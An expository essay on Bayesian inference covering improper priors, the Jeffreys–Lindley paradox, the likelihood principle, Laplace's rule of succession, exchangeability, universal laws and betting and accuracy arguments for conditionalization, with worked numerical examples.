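Jeffreys's rule adds half an imaginary observation to every category, so the 998 empty ones outweigh the data. Each reference prior looks more reasonable on its own, but the credences in the middle row sum to about 126, so nobody could coherently hold them all. Ritov similarly objects that priors which vary with the question do not represent anyone's beliefs. The compromise adds only a thousandth of an observation to each category, which gives sensible and coherent answers here. The compromise's inventors admitted in *Rejoinder to Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun* (2015) that after many years of work they did not expect to find a general solution.

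### What goes wrong with improper priors

Many default priors are improper, including the flat prior for a mean and 1/σ for a standard deviation. They are convenient because the posterior is often still proper. If a length measurement has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1 mm, a flat prior over all lengths gives a normal posterior with the same standard deviation, centred on the measured value. A very wide proper prior would give nearly the same posterior, but the statistician would have to choose its width.

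Sometimes, however, the posterior is improper too. J. B. S. Haldane suggested the prior 1/(p(1 − p)) for a success rate. After three successes and no failures, the posterior density is proportional to p²/(1 − p), which has infinite area near p = 1. Cutting the prior off just below 1 makes the posterior proper, but the result depends mainly on the cut-off. Berger and colleagues therefore consider vague proper priors more dangerous than flat ones. With a flat prior, a simulation will usually fail to converge, which reveals the problem, whereas with a vague proper prior it will produce an essentially arbitrary answer.

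A proper posterior can also be misleading. In an example by Fraser, Monette and Ng, a counter starts on an unknown positive whole number θ and moves to 2θ, to 2θ + 1 or to half of θ rounded down, each with chance 1/3. (From 1, the halving move leaves it at 1.) Someone who sees only its final position, x, knows that it started at 2x, at 2x + 1 or at half of x rounded down. If she gives every starting number equal weight, her credence in each of these three is 1/3. The counter reaches x by halving from both 2x and 2x + 1, so she is 2/3 confident that it halved. But the chance that it halves is 1/3 wherever it starts. This is another failure of conglomerability, like those in de Finetti's lottery. Weighting each number by 1/θ instead brings her credence close to 1/3 when x is large.

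The marginalization paradox, which Mervyn Stone and Philip Dawid published in 1972, has the same source. Two light bulbs of different brands burn for random times X and Y. The first brand fails at θ times the rate of the second, whose failure rate φ is unknown. The ratio z = Y/X has probability density θ/(θ + z)², which does not depend on φ. Suppose θ is either 1 or 4, each with a prior of 1/2, and the ratio is 2. The likelihoods are 1/9 and 4/36, which are equal, so someone who knows only the ratio should keep a credence of 1/2 in each value of θ.

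A colleague who knows both times and has a flat prior over φ gets a different answer. Averaging the likelihood over φ leaves a factor of θ/(θ + z)³, which is 1/27 for θ = 1 and 4/216 for θ = 4, so her credence in θ = 1 is 2/3. This answer depends only on the ratio of the two times, so anyone who knew only the ratio could foresee that learning the times would move their own credence to 2/3, whatever the times were.

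Proper priors never produce such a conflict. *On the proper treatment of improper distributions* (2017) locates the error in the step from "given the times" to "given the ratio alone", which is valid for improper priors only under a further condition that fails here. The conflict also disappears with the prior 1/φ, which does not depend on the unit of time. But *The marginalization paradox and the formal Bayes' law* (2007) points out that the paradox worries objective Bayesians because the priors meant to express ignorance are typically improper.

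Improper priors cause the most trouble in hypothesis testing. An improper flat prior can have any constant height, so a density of 1 everywhere is as good as a density of 100 everywhere. This arbitrary constant cancels in the posterior, but if only one of two hypotheses has a flat prior, the constant stays in the Bayes factor, which can then take any value. One remedy, the intrinsic Bayes factor, uses a few observations to turn the flat prior into a proper one and the rest to compare the hypotheses. The result depends on which observations are used in the first step, so users average over the possible choices.

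### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

Frequentists usually test a null hypothesis, such as "the drug has no effect", by calculating a p-value. This is the probability of getting a result at least as far from the null hypothesis's prediction as the observed one, if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less.

Suppose 10,000 measurements with a standard deviation of 1 have an average of 0.0196. The standard error of the average is 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so the result is 1.96 standard errors from zero and the p-value is 0.05. A Bayesian who compares the null hypothesis of no effect with the hypothesis that there is some effect needs a prior for the effect's size, and might choose a standard normal distribution. If the null is true, the probability density of the observed average is 39.9 × e^(−1.96²/2), or 5.84. If there is an effect,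 the average has a normal distribution with a standard deviation just over 1, and its density at 0.0196 is 0.399. The Bayes factor is 5.84/0.399, or about 15 to 1 in favour of the null. Someone who began with a credence of 1/2 in the null raises it to 0.94.

The data are about 6.8 times as probable under an effect of exactly 0.0196 as under the null. But the standard normal prior assigns less than 1 percent probability to effects between 0.01 and 0.03, and an average this close to zero would be extremely improbable under most of the effects it allows. The Bayes factor therefore depends heavily on the width of the prior.

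| Standard deviation of the prior for the effect | Bayes factor for the null |
|---|---|
| 0.017 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 14.7 |
| 10 | 147 |

Jeffreys noted the discrepancy in 1939 and thought it would rarely matter in practice. Dennis Lindley made it famous in 1957 by showing that for any p-value, however small, a large enough sample makes the Bayes factor favour the null as strongly as one likes. Maurice Bartlett added in the same year that support for the null also grows without limit as the prior widens, so a flat prior cannot work here.

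The paradox can also divide Bayesians. According to *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* (2025), two Bayesians with the same data and the same form of prior can reach opposite conclusions because they chose different scales for it. In the paper's example, the Bayes factor switches from favoring one hypothesis to favoring the other at a prior standard deviation of about 0.064. More data do not remove this dependence, although they do wash out most priors when the aim is only to estimate an effect.

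Wijayatunga (2025), in *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, attributes the paradox to testing an exact value when the real question is whether the effect is small enough to ignore. This explanation fits most drug trials, where nobody believes that an effect is exactly zero and an effect of 0.02 standard deviations may have no practical importance. It fits particle physics less well, because physicists often take seriously that a null hypothesis holds far more precisely than they can measure, as Cousins (2013) explains in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*. They announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 on results of about five standard errors. For a result that strong, the prior would have to be some 270,000 times as wide as the standard error for the Bayes factor to favour the null. Cousins finds realistic cases in which the Bayes factor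 favours the null at four standard errors.

*Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) constructs priors that express indifference to the sample size, so that the Bayes factor no longer grows with it. For normal priors centred on zero, a p-value of 0.05 gives a Bayes factor of at most about 2.1 to 1 against the null, whatever the prior's width or the sample size. On any of these priors, it is therefore a mistake to read "significant at 5 percent" as strong evidence against an exact null.

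### The likelihood principle

A coin lands heads nine times and tails three times. To test whether it is fair or biased towards heads, a frequentist has to know why the tossing stopped. If the plan was to toss 12 times, the p-value is the probability of nine or more heads in 12 tosses of a fair coin, which is 299/4096 = 0.073. If the plan was to stop at the third tail, it is the probability of at most two tails in the first 11 tosses, which is 67/2048 = 0.033. At the 5% level, the result is significant under the second plan but not the first.

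The likelihoods are 220p⁹(1 − p)³ for the first plan and 55p⁹(1 − p)³ for the second. They differ only by a factor of 4, which cancels in Bayes's theorem, so the posterior is the same for anyone whose prior does not depend on the plan. The likelihood principle generalizes this by treating two results as equivalent evidence about an unknown quantity if their likelihoods are proportional for every value of that quantity.

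Jeffreys's rule violates the likelihood principle because it bases the prior on Fisher information, which depends on the sampling plan. Suppose a coin with chance p of heads lands heads 9 times and tails 3 times. If the plan was to toss until the third tail, the prior is proportional to 1/((1 − p)√p), and the credence in heads on the next toss is 0.76, compared with 0.73 if the plan was to toss 12 times.

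In 1962 Allan Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle from two premises that many frequentists accept. The sufficiency principle holds that two results are equivalent as evidence if they share a summary that keeps all the information in the data about the unknown quantity. The weak conditionality principle holds that if a coin toss decides which of two experiments to run, the evidence is the same as if the chosen experiment had been run on its own.

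Suppose we toss a second, fair coin to choose between the two plans. By the conditionality principle, nine heads and three tails under each plan are the same evidence whether or not the second coin chose that plan. In the combined experiment, the two results have proportional likelihoods, so a summary can leave out which plan the coin chose. By the sufficiency principle, the results are then equivalent evidence in the combined experiment, so by the conditionality principle they are also equivalent when each plan is carried out on its own.

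Deborah Mayo's *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* (2013) disputes Birnbaum's proof of the principle. For a frequentist, evidence depends on the probabilities of results that did not happen. Birnbaum's use of sufficiency relies on those probabilities in the combined experiment, while conditionality requires those in the experiment actually performed. Mayo argues that one cannot consistently use both sets of probabilities.

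Evans (2013) argues in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?* that Birnbaum left out a premise. Once it is added, Evans says, sufficiency plays no role and the result rests on a known flaw in conditionality, which makes it almost vacuous. Mayo replied in *Rejoinder* (2014) that the fault lies in the proof, not in the conditionality principle.

*A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem* (2017) defends the proof and says that Mayo blocked it only by giving sufficiency a different meaning. In 2015, the philosopher Greg Gandenberger responded to the charge that the proof is fallacious and offered a new one that rules out some earlier ways of avoiding the conclusion. He also warned against treating such proofs as arguments against frequentist methods, since someone may care how often a method errs even if error rates do not measure evidence.

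Birnbaum's theorem shows that his premises, in the form he gave them, conflict with using p-values as measures of evidence, but a frequentist can reject the premises in that form. Bayesians hardly need the theorem, because a form of the likelihood principle follows from conditional probability for anyone with a proper prior, as Evans (2014) notes in *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*.

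### Guaranteed error rates

Frequentists defend their methods with guarantees that hold whatever the true value is. A test at the 5 percent level rejects a true null hypothesis at most 5 percent of the time. A 95 percent confidence interval, which is a range calculated from the data, contains the true value in at least 95 percent of repeated experiments. Neither guarantee requires a prior, so readers don't have to accept the author's opinions.

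Ritov adds that the likelihood principle is the wrong guide for science. Many unreliable findings come from researchers who keep collecting data until the p-value falls below 0.05. If they collect enough, they are certain to reach that threshold even if the null is true, so a method that ignores the stopping rule by design seems a strange remedy.

Bayesians can reply that a Bayes factor is much harder to manipulate. If an exact null is true and the rival hypothesis has a proper prior, the expected Bayes factor against the null is 1 at every stage. The chance that it reaches 20 is therefore at most 1/20, however long the researcher keeps sampling. Not every Bayesian method has this guarantee. If a researcher spreads her credence smoothly over all effects, with no positive credence on zero, and keeps sampling, her 95 percent interval will eventually exclude zero even if the true effect is zero.

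In *Possibilistic inferential models*, Martin (2025) raises a more general objection. He requires that a method rarely give high probability to false hypotheses, and cites a theorem by Balch and colleagues that no posterior meets this requirement for every hypothesis. Suppose a measurement has a standard error of 1, the true effect is 0 and the prior is flat. The false hypothesis that the effect is more than 0.01 away from 0 then has a posterior probability above 0.99 whatever the measurement. Martin says that less contrived hypotheses are affected too, and proposes replacing probabilities with a less precise measure of uncertainty.

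A subjective Bayesian will answer that someone with no special reason to suspect a value near 0 should doubt that the effect lies in such a narrow range, and that someone with such a reason should not have a flat prior. This is a good answer for a person who has real opinions, but a much weaker one for a default prior, whose users claim to have put no opinion into it.

Bayesians also argue that frequentist guarantees can be irrelevant to the case at hand. Suppose each of two independent readings is equally likely to be 1 above or 1 below an unknown number. A statistician guesses the average if the readings differ, and 1 below the shared reading if they agree. She will be right 75 percent of the time. But when the readings differ she knows her guess is right, and when they agree it has only an even chance of being right, so reporting 75 percent would be misleading in either case. Many frequentists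 accept this and calculate error rates separately for the two cases, though there is no agreed rule for which features of the data should be used to separate cases.

Bayesian and frequentist methods often agree in practice. With large samples and one unknown, 95 percent intervals from Jeffreys's prior contain the true value in very nearly 95 percent of repetitions. This is one reason people who reject Jeffreys's reasoning still use his prior.

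### Checking priors in practice

Many applied statisticians now look for priors that are good enough and then check them. A weakly informative prior is wide enough for the data to dominate but narrow enough to make absurd values improbable. For a drug that might change blood pressure by a few units, such a prior would allow a change of 20 but make a change of 500 very unlikely.

One check uses the prior predictive distribution, which *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) defines as the distribution of the data before anyone observes them. A statistician draws values of the unknown quantities from her prior, simulates data from each and judges whether the results look plausible. Suppose she models a success rate through its log odds and gives the log odds a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, which she considers vague. Her credence that the rate is below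 1 percent or above 99 percent is then about 0.65. With a standard deviation of 1.5, it falls to about 0.002. Few people would notice this difference by looking at the priors alone.

Sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation with other reasonable priors. For the 10,000 measurements, a researcher can report that the Bayes factor switches from favoring one hypothesis to favoring the other when the prior's standard deviation is about 0.064, and readers can judge whether they expect effects larger or smaller than that. *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* gives a formula for such switching points. *Bounds on Intrinsic Bayes Factors and Least Favorable Intrinsic Priors* (2026) replaces the usual average over training samples with the most extreme case, which gives a bound on the Bayes factor instead of a single value.

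These checks work best with a few unknowns. Berger and colleagues warn that varying several vague priors at once can be difficult in a complex problem, and a model with thousands of unknowns has far more combinations of priors than anyone can try.

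## Probabilities for events that have never been observed

The choice between default priors matters most when the data contain no example of the event. Suppose an engineer has tested ten valves of a new type and none has failed. The observed frequency of failure is 0, but ten tests are too few for her to be certain that the next valve will work. Bayes's essay contains the oldest method for finding a better estimate.

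### Bayes's table and the rule of succession

Bayes, in *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*, imagined a level square table on which a ball is equally likely to stop anywhere. Someone throws a ball and draws a line through its resting point, parallel to the left and right edges. She then throws a second ball n times and counts a success whenever it stops to the left of the line. The chance of success, p, is the line's distance from the left edge divided by the width of the table. p is the same on every throw and has a uniform prior.

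With this prior, the credence in a particular series of k successes and n − k failures is the average of pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over all values of p from 0 to 1. Zabell (1989) gives the credence in success on the next throw as the ratio of two such averages:

∫pᵏ⁺¹(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dp / ∫pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dp = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. We can also derive it from the table without calculus. After n throws of the second ball there are n + 1 resting points, counting the first ball's, and they divide the width of the table into n + 2 gaps. All the throws are alike, so someone who knows only the order of the points should think the next ball equally likely to land in any gap. Of these gaps, k + 1 lie to the left of the line.

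Ritov observes that this reasoning also holds for an uneven table. Even if balls tend to stop near the middle, the first ball is equally likely to take any place in the order, so each number of successes from 0 to n has a probability of 1/(n + 1). Bayes extended the rule to any event about which we know nothing in advance because, he argued, we then have no reason to expect one number of successes more than another. For the valves, the rule gives a credence of 1/12 that the next one will fail.

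### The sunrise

In his appendix to the essay, Price imagined a person newly brought into the world who watches the sun. From the first sunrise he learns only that such a thing can happen. After he has seen the sun return once, the odds are 3 to 1 that the chance of another return is better than even. Price added that no finite number of returns would produce certainty, and that the calculation assumes "a previous total ignorance of nature". Someone who has already found nature to be regular may reasonably draw much stronger conclusions from a few observations.

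Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902), took recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds that the sun will rise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to 1. *The sun always rises?* (2009) notes that he is often criticized for this figure, although he immediately added that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what causes days and seasons. He therefore offered his rule of succession to someone who knows only the number of successes and failures, and hardly anyone who wants a forecast knows so little.

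### Which prior after ten failures

Carnap's rule for two kinds also covers other default priors. With a = λ/2, the credence in success on the next trial, after k successes in n trials, is (k + a)/(n + 2a). The uniform prior has a = 1, Jeffreys's has a = 1/2 and Haldane's has a = 0.

| Prior | After 0 successes in 10 trials | After 3 successes in 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1/12 = 0.083 | 0.333 |
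| Jeffreys | 1/22 = 0.045 | 0.318 |
| Haldane | 0 | 0.300 |

Haldane's posterior is improper when there are no successes, so the 0 in the table is strictly the limit as a shrinks towards 0. The priors nearly agree when there are three successes, but when there are none, the uniform prior makes the event almost twice as probable as Jeffreys's does, and Haldane's gives it probability 0.

Laplace's rule usually gives probabilities that are too high, according to *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*. The rule assigns a credence of 1/2 to success on the first trial, so in 2003 it would have given the Gherkin, a new London office tower, an even chance of collapsing within a year. After 19 years without a collapse, it would still have given a 1/21 chance of collapse in the next year. The remedy is to base the first credence on the record of similar cases. If that credence is 1/M, a suitable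 prior gives 1/(M + N) after N years without the event. For a building with M = 10,000, the 19 years make almost no difference.

A person also has to decide how fast to learn from new trials. Epoch AI, a research organization, discusses this choice in *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to a version of the rule designed for forecasting AI. Someone who starts with a probability of 1/100 and counts that as one imaginary success in 100 trials will be at 1/200 after 100 real failures. If she counts it as ten imaginary successes in 1,000 trials, she will be at 1/110 after the same failures.

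### Cutting time into trials

Each test of a valve is a natural trial, but an earthquake forecast covers a period of time, and nothing determines how long a trial should be. Under the uniform prior, every possible number of successes in N trials is equally probable in advance, so the credence in no successes (here, no earthquakes) is 1/(N + 1). The credence that an earthquake will occur in a given decade therefore depends on how many trials the decade is divided into.

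| Length of a trial | Trials in a decade | Credence in an earthquake in the first decade | The same for the second decade, after none in the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decade | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Year | 10 | 10/11, or 91% | 10/21, or 48% |
| Day | 3,652 | 99.97% | 49.99% |

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, trace the disagreement to the priors. A uniform prior over the chance of an earthquake in a decade is not uniform over the chance in a year, just as a uniform prior over a square's side is not uniform over its area. They replace the trials with a constant but unknown rate of λ events per year. The probability of no event in t years is then e^(−λt), and the likelihood of S events at particular moments in T years is λˢe^(−λT).

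For λ they use the prior 1/λ, which has the same form whatever the unit of time. The posterior is proportional to λˢ⁻¹e^(−λT), and averaging e^(−λt) over it gives the credence that the next t years will bring no event:

∫λˢ⁻¹e^(−λ(T + t)) dλ / ∫λˢ⁻¹e^(−λT) dλ = (T/(T + t))ˢ = (1 + t/T)⁻ˢ

If S is 0, both integrals are infinite and the formula would make the person certain that the event will never happen. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one imaginary event, which changes the exponent to −(S + 1). This amounts to a flat prior over λ. The result still does not depend on the unit of time, because changing the unit only multiplies a flat prior by a constant. After ten years without an earthquake, the credence in at least one is 1/2 for the next decade and 1/11 for the next year.

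The formula solves only the problem of units. It still assumes a constant rate, and it gives no usable answer before there are data because the prior is improper. Sevilla and Erdil also warn that the imaginary event makes very low rates improbable, so the formula works poorly when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

The estimate also depends on when the record starts. A forecaster who begins her record at the first known event should not count that event, since a record chosen in this way was bound to contain it. Price likewise did not count the first sunrise. Sevilla and Erdil apply the method to earthquakes in Chile of magnitude 8 or more. Based on the three since February 2010, the 1/λ prior gives a credence of about 62 percent, as of 2022, in another before 2030, while Laplace's rule with months as trials gives 76 percent. Based on the 14 since 1906, the 1/λ prior gives 56 percent,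 and Laplace's rule with years as trials gives about 60 percent.

### Exchangeability

The table, valve and earthquake examples all involve an unknown chance or rate. Zabell finds this approach unsatisfactory for some other inductions, such as recording the colours of ravens. There the observer is sampling a population, and it is unclear what the chance that a raven is black would be. De Finetti's theorem about series whose order does not matter avoids this difficulty because it makes no use of chances.

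De Finetti called a series exchangeable for a person if her credence in a sequence of results does not depend on their order, so that she finds HHT, HTH and THH equally probable. He proved that if an infinite series of tosses is exchangeable for her, her credences are as if the coin had an unknown chance p of heads. There is exactly one prior over the numbers from 0 to 1 such that her credence in any particular sequence of k heads in n tosses is the average of pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over that prior.

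A series of 1,000 tosses shows why. Given the total number of heads, she finds every order equally probable, so she can treat the first few tosses as draws without replacement from an urn of 1,000 balls. If she is sure that there will be 500 heads, her credence in heads on the first two tosses is 500/1000 × 499/999, or 0.2497, compared with 0.25 for independent tosses of a fair coin. The difference shrinks as the series gets longer and vanishes when it is endless. *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (2024) deals with the size of such differences for finite series. In an endless series, her prior over p is just her credence about the proportion of heads, so it concerns tosses rather than chances. According to *More Uses of Exchangeability* (2009), the usual Bayesian assumption of independent data from an unknown distribution, with a prior over the distribution, is logically equivalent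 to assuming that the data are exchangeable.

The theorem implies that in an infinite exchangeable series, seeing heads never makes further heads less probable. The prior that favoured mixed sequences of three tosses is exchangeable, but it lowers the credence in a third head to 1/4 after two heads, so it can't be extended to an infinite exchangeable series. A gambler who thinks tails is "due" must believe that order matters or that the series will end.

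Exchangeability alone does not imply Laplace's rule. Someone who is certain that a coin is fair also has exchangeable credences, but she learns nothing from the tosses. To get the rule, a person must also consider every possible number of heads equally probable, for every length of series. *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016) points out that de Finetti did not think reason requires exchangeability. He saw it as a judgement that a person may or may not make about a given series.

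Exchangeability is usually the wrong judgement for the weather, because the order of the days matters. Five rainy days followed by five dry ones contain as many rainy days as ten days that alternate between rain and sun, so Laplace's rule gives a credence of 1/2 in rain tomorrow after either series. A more sensible person considers which kind of day followed which. In the first series, a dry day came after a dry day four times out of four, so if she applies Laplace's rule only to the days after dry ones, her credence in rain is 1/6. If the alternating series ended on a dry day, all four earlier dry days were followed by rain, and her credence is 5/6. This method suits a person whose credence in a series depends only on its first day and on how often each kind of day follows a rainy day and a dry one. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved a counterpart of de Finetti's theorem for such people,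 in which unknown chances of rain after a rainy day and after a dry day replace the single unknown chance of rain.

De Finetti studied trials of several kinds. A doctor may think the order of patients irrelevant among men and among women, without thinking men and women interchangeable. She then has a joint prior over two unknown chances of recovery, one for each group. If that prior makes the two chances likely to be close, recoveries among men raise her credence that a woman will recover, which de Finetti saw as a form of reasoning by analogy. Such grouping helps little when the chance itself changes over time. A bridge's first ten years without a collapse are weak evidence about its sixtieth year, when the steel has corroded.

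### Universal laws

Laplace's rule supports confident predictions about the next case but not about all cases. After n successes in a row, the credence that the next m trials will all succeed is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After Laplace's 5,000 years of sunrises, the credence that the sun will rise every day for another 5,000 years is about 1/2, and for another five million years about 1/1,000. The credence approaches 0 as m grows, so the credence that the sun will rise every day forever is 0, however many sunrises anyone has seen.

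Finite populations raise a similar problem. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015) recounts how the philosopher C. D. Broad showed in 1918 that if someone gives equal credence to every possible composition of a population, a general law about it has almost no chance of becoming probable. If she has seen 1,000 of a million ravens and all were black, her credence that all million are black is 1,001/1,000,001, or about 0.1 percent.

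Carnap accepted this. He thought an engineer who relies on a law when building a bridge needs to be confident only that it will hold for that bridge, not throughout the universe. But scientists do seem to become confident of laws, and a theory on which they are always certain that an unlimited law is false describes them badly.

Dorothy Wrinch and Jeffreys proposed fixing this in 1921 by giving the law a positive prior of its own. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) works out a simple case, with a credence of 1/2 that the chance of success is exactly 1 and the other 1/2 spread evenly from 0 to 1. A run of n successes has probability 1 if the law is true and 1/(n + 1) under the even spread, so the posterior of the law is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Observing ten black ravens raises it from 0.5 to 0.92.

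The lump of credence on the law also strengthens predictions of the next case. As Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) discuss in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, Haldane published the resulting formula in 1932, a year before Jeffreys gave his own version. The credence in another success is

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 3)/(n + 2)

which falls short of 1 by only 1/(n + 2)². After ten successes, the credence in an exception is 1/144, where Laplace's rule gives 1/12. The same applies to the engineer's valves. If she starts with a credence of 1/2 that valves of this type never fail, her credence that the eleventh will fail is also 1/144. Robert and colleagues describe a more even-handed version by Jeffreys, which sets aside equal lumps for "all" and "none". With lumps of 1/4 each, her credence in a failure is 1/78.

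The size of the lump matters less as evidence accumulates. Someone who gives a law a prior of 0.01 reaches a credence of 0.1 after ten successes and 0.91 after 1,000. A single exception reduces everyone's credence in the law to 0. Some philosophers have also tried to repair Carnap's system from within. Zabell's *Confirming universal generalizations* changes Carnap's family of rules in just one respect, so that evidence can support universal laws. Holm's *Non-zero probabilities for universal generalizations* (2013) instead lets the evidence adjust the rule itself, so that an endless run of uniform results has a positive probability.

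None of these repairs settles which statements should get a lump of prior probability. "All ravens are black" and "all ravens are black until 2100 and white afterwards" make the black ravens seen so far equally probable. Observing more black ravens before 2100 raises the credence in both statements by the same factor, so the ratio of the two credences stays the same as in the prior. Anyone who is far more confident of the first must have been so before seeing any ravens.

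## Updating on new evidence

The reasoning about the ravens assumed that people update by conditionalization. The probability axioms do not require this, because they apply only to a person's credences at a single time.

Suppose a geologist is waiting for the result of a test drilling. Her credence that the drill will find porous rock is 0.5. Her current credence that the site has oil is 0.6 conditional on the rock being porous, and 0.2 conditional on it not being porous. If the drill brings up porous rock, conditionalization requires her credence in oil to become 0.6. If she moves to 0.5 instead, she violates conditionalization, but her credences can still be coherent both before and after the result. Conditionalization therefore needs a defence separate from the defence of coherence.

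### A sure loss from a bad plan

Lewis found a betting argument for conditionalization, which Paul Teller published in 1973. Suppose the geologist plans to move to 0.5 if the rock is porous, and a bookmaker knows this. Before the drilling, he sells her three tickets at prices she considers fair:

- Ticket 1 pays $100 if the rock is porous and there is oil. Her credence in this is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so she pays $30.
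- Ticket 2 pays $60 if the rock is not porous, and she pays $30.
- Ticket 3 pays $10 if the rock is porous, and she pays $5.

If the rock is porous, ticket 1 has become a plain bet on oil. Her credence in oil is now 0.5, so she sells the ticket back to him for $50.

| | Rock is porous | Rock is not porous |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the three tickets | −$65 | −$65 |
| Ticket 1, sold back | +$50 | $0 |
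| Ticket 2 | $0 | +$60 |
| Ticket 3 | +$10 | $0 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

Tickets 1 and 2 together amount to buying a $100 bet on oil for $60, with a refund if the rock is not porous. If the rock is porous, she sells the bet for $50. Ticket 3 spreads this loss so that she loses the same amount whether or not the rock is porous. Her loss per dollar staked is (0.6 − 0.5) × 0.5 = $0.05. If she planned to move above 0.6, the bookmaker would reverse the trades. Brian Skyrms proved the converse, that someone who plans to conditionalize is safe from such strategies.

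Christensen's objection to bets placed at different times has less force here than against Reflection, because the geologist has both her conditional credence and her plan before the drilling. If the rock is porous, a ticket on oil is worth $60 by her conditional credence but will be worth $50 under her plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that this is a kind of inconsistency, but says that breaking the probability axioms is more like believing a contradiction.

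Van Fraassen pointed out a more serious limit. The bookmaker has to know before the drilling whether she will move above or below 0.6. If she reacts to the result without a plan, he cannot be sure which trades to make. The argument therefore shows at most that she should not plan to update in any other way. It doesn't show that she must have a plan or carry it out.

### Why the expected posterior equals the prior

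Before the drilling, the geologist's credence in oil is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. If she plans to conditionalize, she expects to end at 0.6 or 0.2 with equal probability, so her expected posterior is also 0.4. This holds for any set of possible findings E₁ to Eₙ, exactly one of which she will learn:

Cr(E₁) × Cr(H | E₁) + … + Cr(Eₙ) × Cr(H | Eₙ) = Cr(H and E₁) + … + Cr(H and Eₙ) = Cr(H)

Nobody can coherently expect her evidence to make her more confident on average. Suppose a scientist has a credence of 0.8 in her theory and is 95 percent sure that an experiment will come out in its favour. If a favourable result would raise her credence to 0.82, an unfavourable one must lower it to 0.42, because 0.95 × 0.82 + 0.05 × 0.42 = 0.8. In general, someone who is almost certain that a result will slightly raise her credence must accept that the opposite result would lower it much more.

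Under the geologist's original plan, her expected future credence is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35. This is 0.05 below her present credence, and that gap equals her loss per dollar. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same gap to test machine-learning models, most of which only approximate conditionalization. For a yes-or-no question with a gap of d, a bookmaker can be certain of taking at most d/(1 + d) of a bettor's starting money, which is 4.8 percent in the geologist's case. Such gaps also affected the models' choice of which data to collect next, but how much harm this did depended mainly on how accurate their predictions were.

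### Which plan should leave her most accurate?

An accuracy argument also supports conditionalization. In *Justifying conditionalisation*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) asked which updating rule a person should expect to lead to the best credences. The table compares three plans by the Brier penalty the geologist expects for her credence in oil after drilling.

| Plan | Credence in oil if porous | Credence in oil if not porous | Expected penalty |
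|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the drilling | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.240 |
| Her original plan | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.205 |
| Conditionalize | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.200 |

A plan to be certain of oil exactly when there is oil would have a penalty of 0, but she couldn't follow it, since the drilling may give the same result either way. A plan she can follow must recommend the same credences wherever her evidence is the same. The proof, which *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) traces to Peter Brown, therefore considers each possible finding separately. Because the score is strictly proper, the credence in oil with the lowest expected penalty, by her conditional credences, is 0.6 if the rock is porous and 0.2 if it is not. A plan's overall expected penalty is the sum of its expected penalties in the two cases, weighted by their probabilities, so the plan that is best in each case is also best overall.

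The argument assumes that people should maximize expected value. Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow replaced this assumption with Lara Buchak's theory, which lets people give extra weight to bad outcomes, and found that conditionalizing is then no longer the best plan.

Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy‐Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, do not use expected values. They add the penalty for a person's prior to the penalty for the credences her plan gives her, and show that any prior combined with a plan not to conditionalize on it is dominated. In the geologist's case, the total can include the penalties for her prior credences in porous rock and oil and for her later credence in oil.

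| | Her prior and plan | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Prior credence in porous rock | 0.5 | 0.507 |
| Prior credence in oil | 0.4 | 0.376 |
| Planned credence in oil if porous | 0.5 | 0.524 |
| Planned credence in oil if not porous | 0.2 | 0.224 |
| Penalty if porous, with oil | 0.860 | 0.859 |
| Penalty if porous, without oil | 0.660 | 0.659 |
| Penalty if not porous, with oil | 1.250 | 1.249 |
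| Penalty if not porous, without oil | 0.450 | 0.449 |

The alternative combines a prior with a plan to conditionalize on it, and is slightly more accurate in every case. But the result shows only that the geologist's combination of prior and plan is flawed, so she could also fix the flaw by keeping her plan and changing her prior.

### From the plan to the act

Like the betting argument, both accuracy arguments concern plans for updating. Someone may accept that she should have planned to move to 0.6 and still ask why she should move there now that she has seen the porous rock.

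Leitgeb and Pettigrew argue in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II* (2010) that a person who gains new evidence should adopt the credence with the lowest expected penalty for inaccuracy, calculated with her old credences and counting only the cases that the evidence leaves open. For example, if her credence was 0.3 that the rock is porous and holds oil, and 0.2 that it is porous without oil, then on learning that it is porous she should choose the credence x in oil that minimizes 0.3(1 − x)² + 0.2x². This gives x = 0.6, the same credence as conditionalization. Pettigrew later gave up this argument, then took it up again in *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023). Dmitri Gallow reaches the same result by counting every case but giving all credences the same value in the cases that the evidence excludes.

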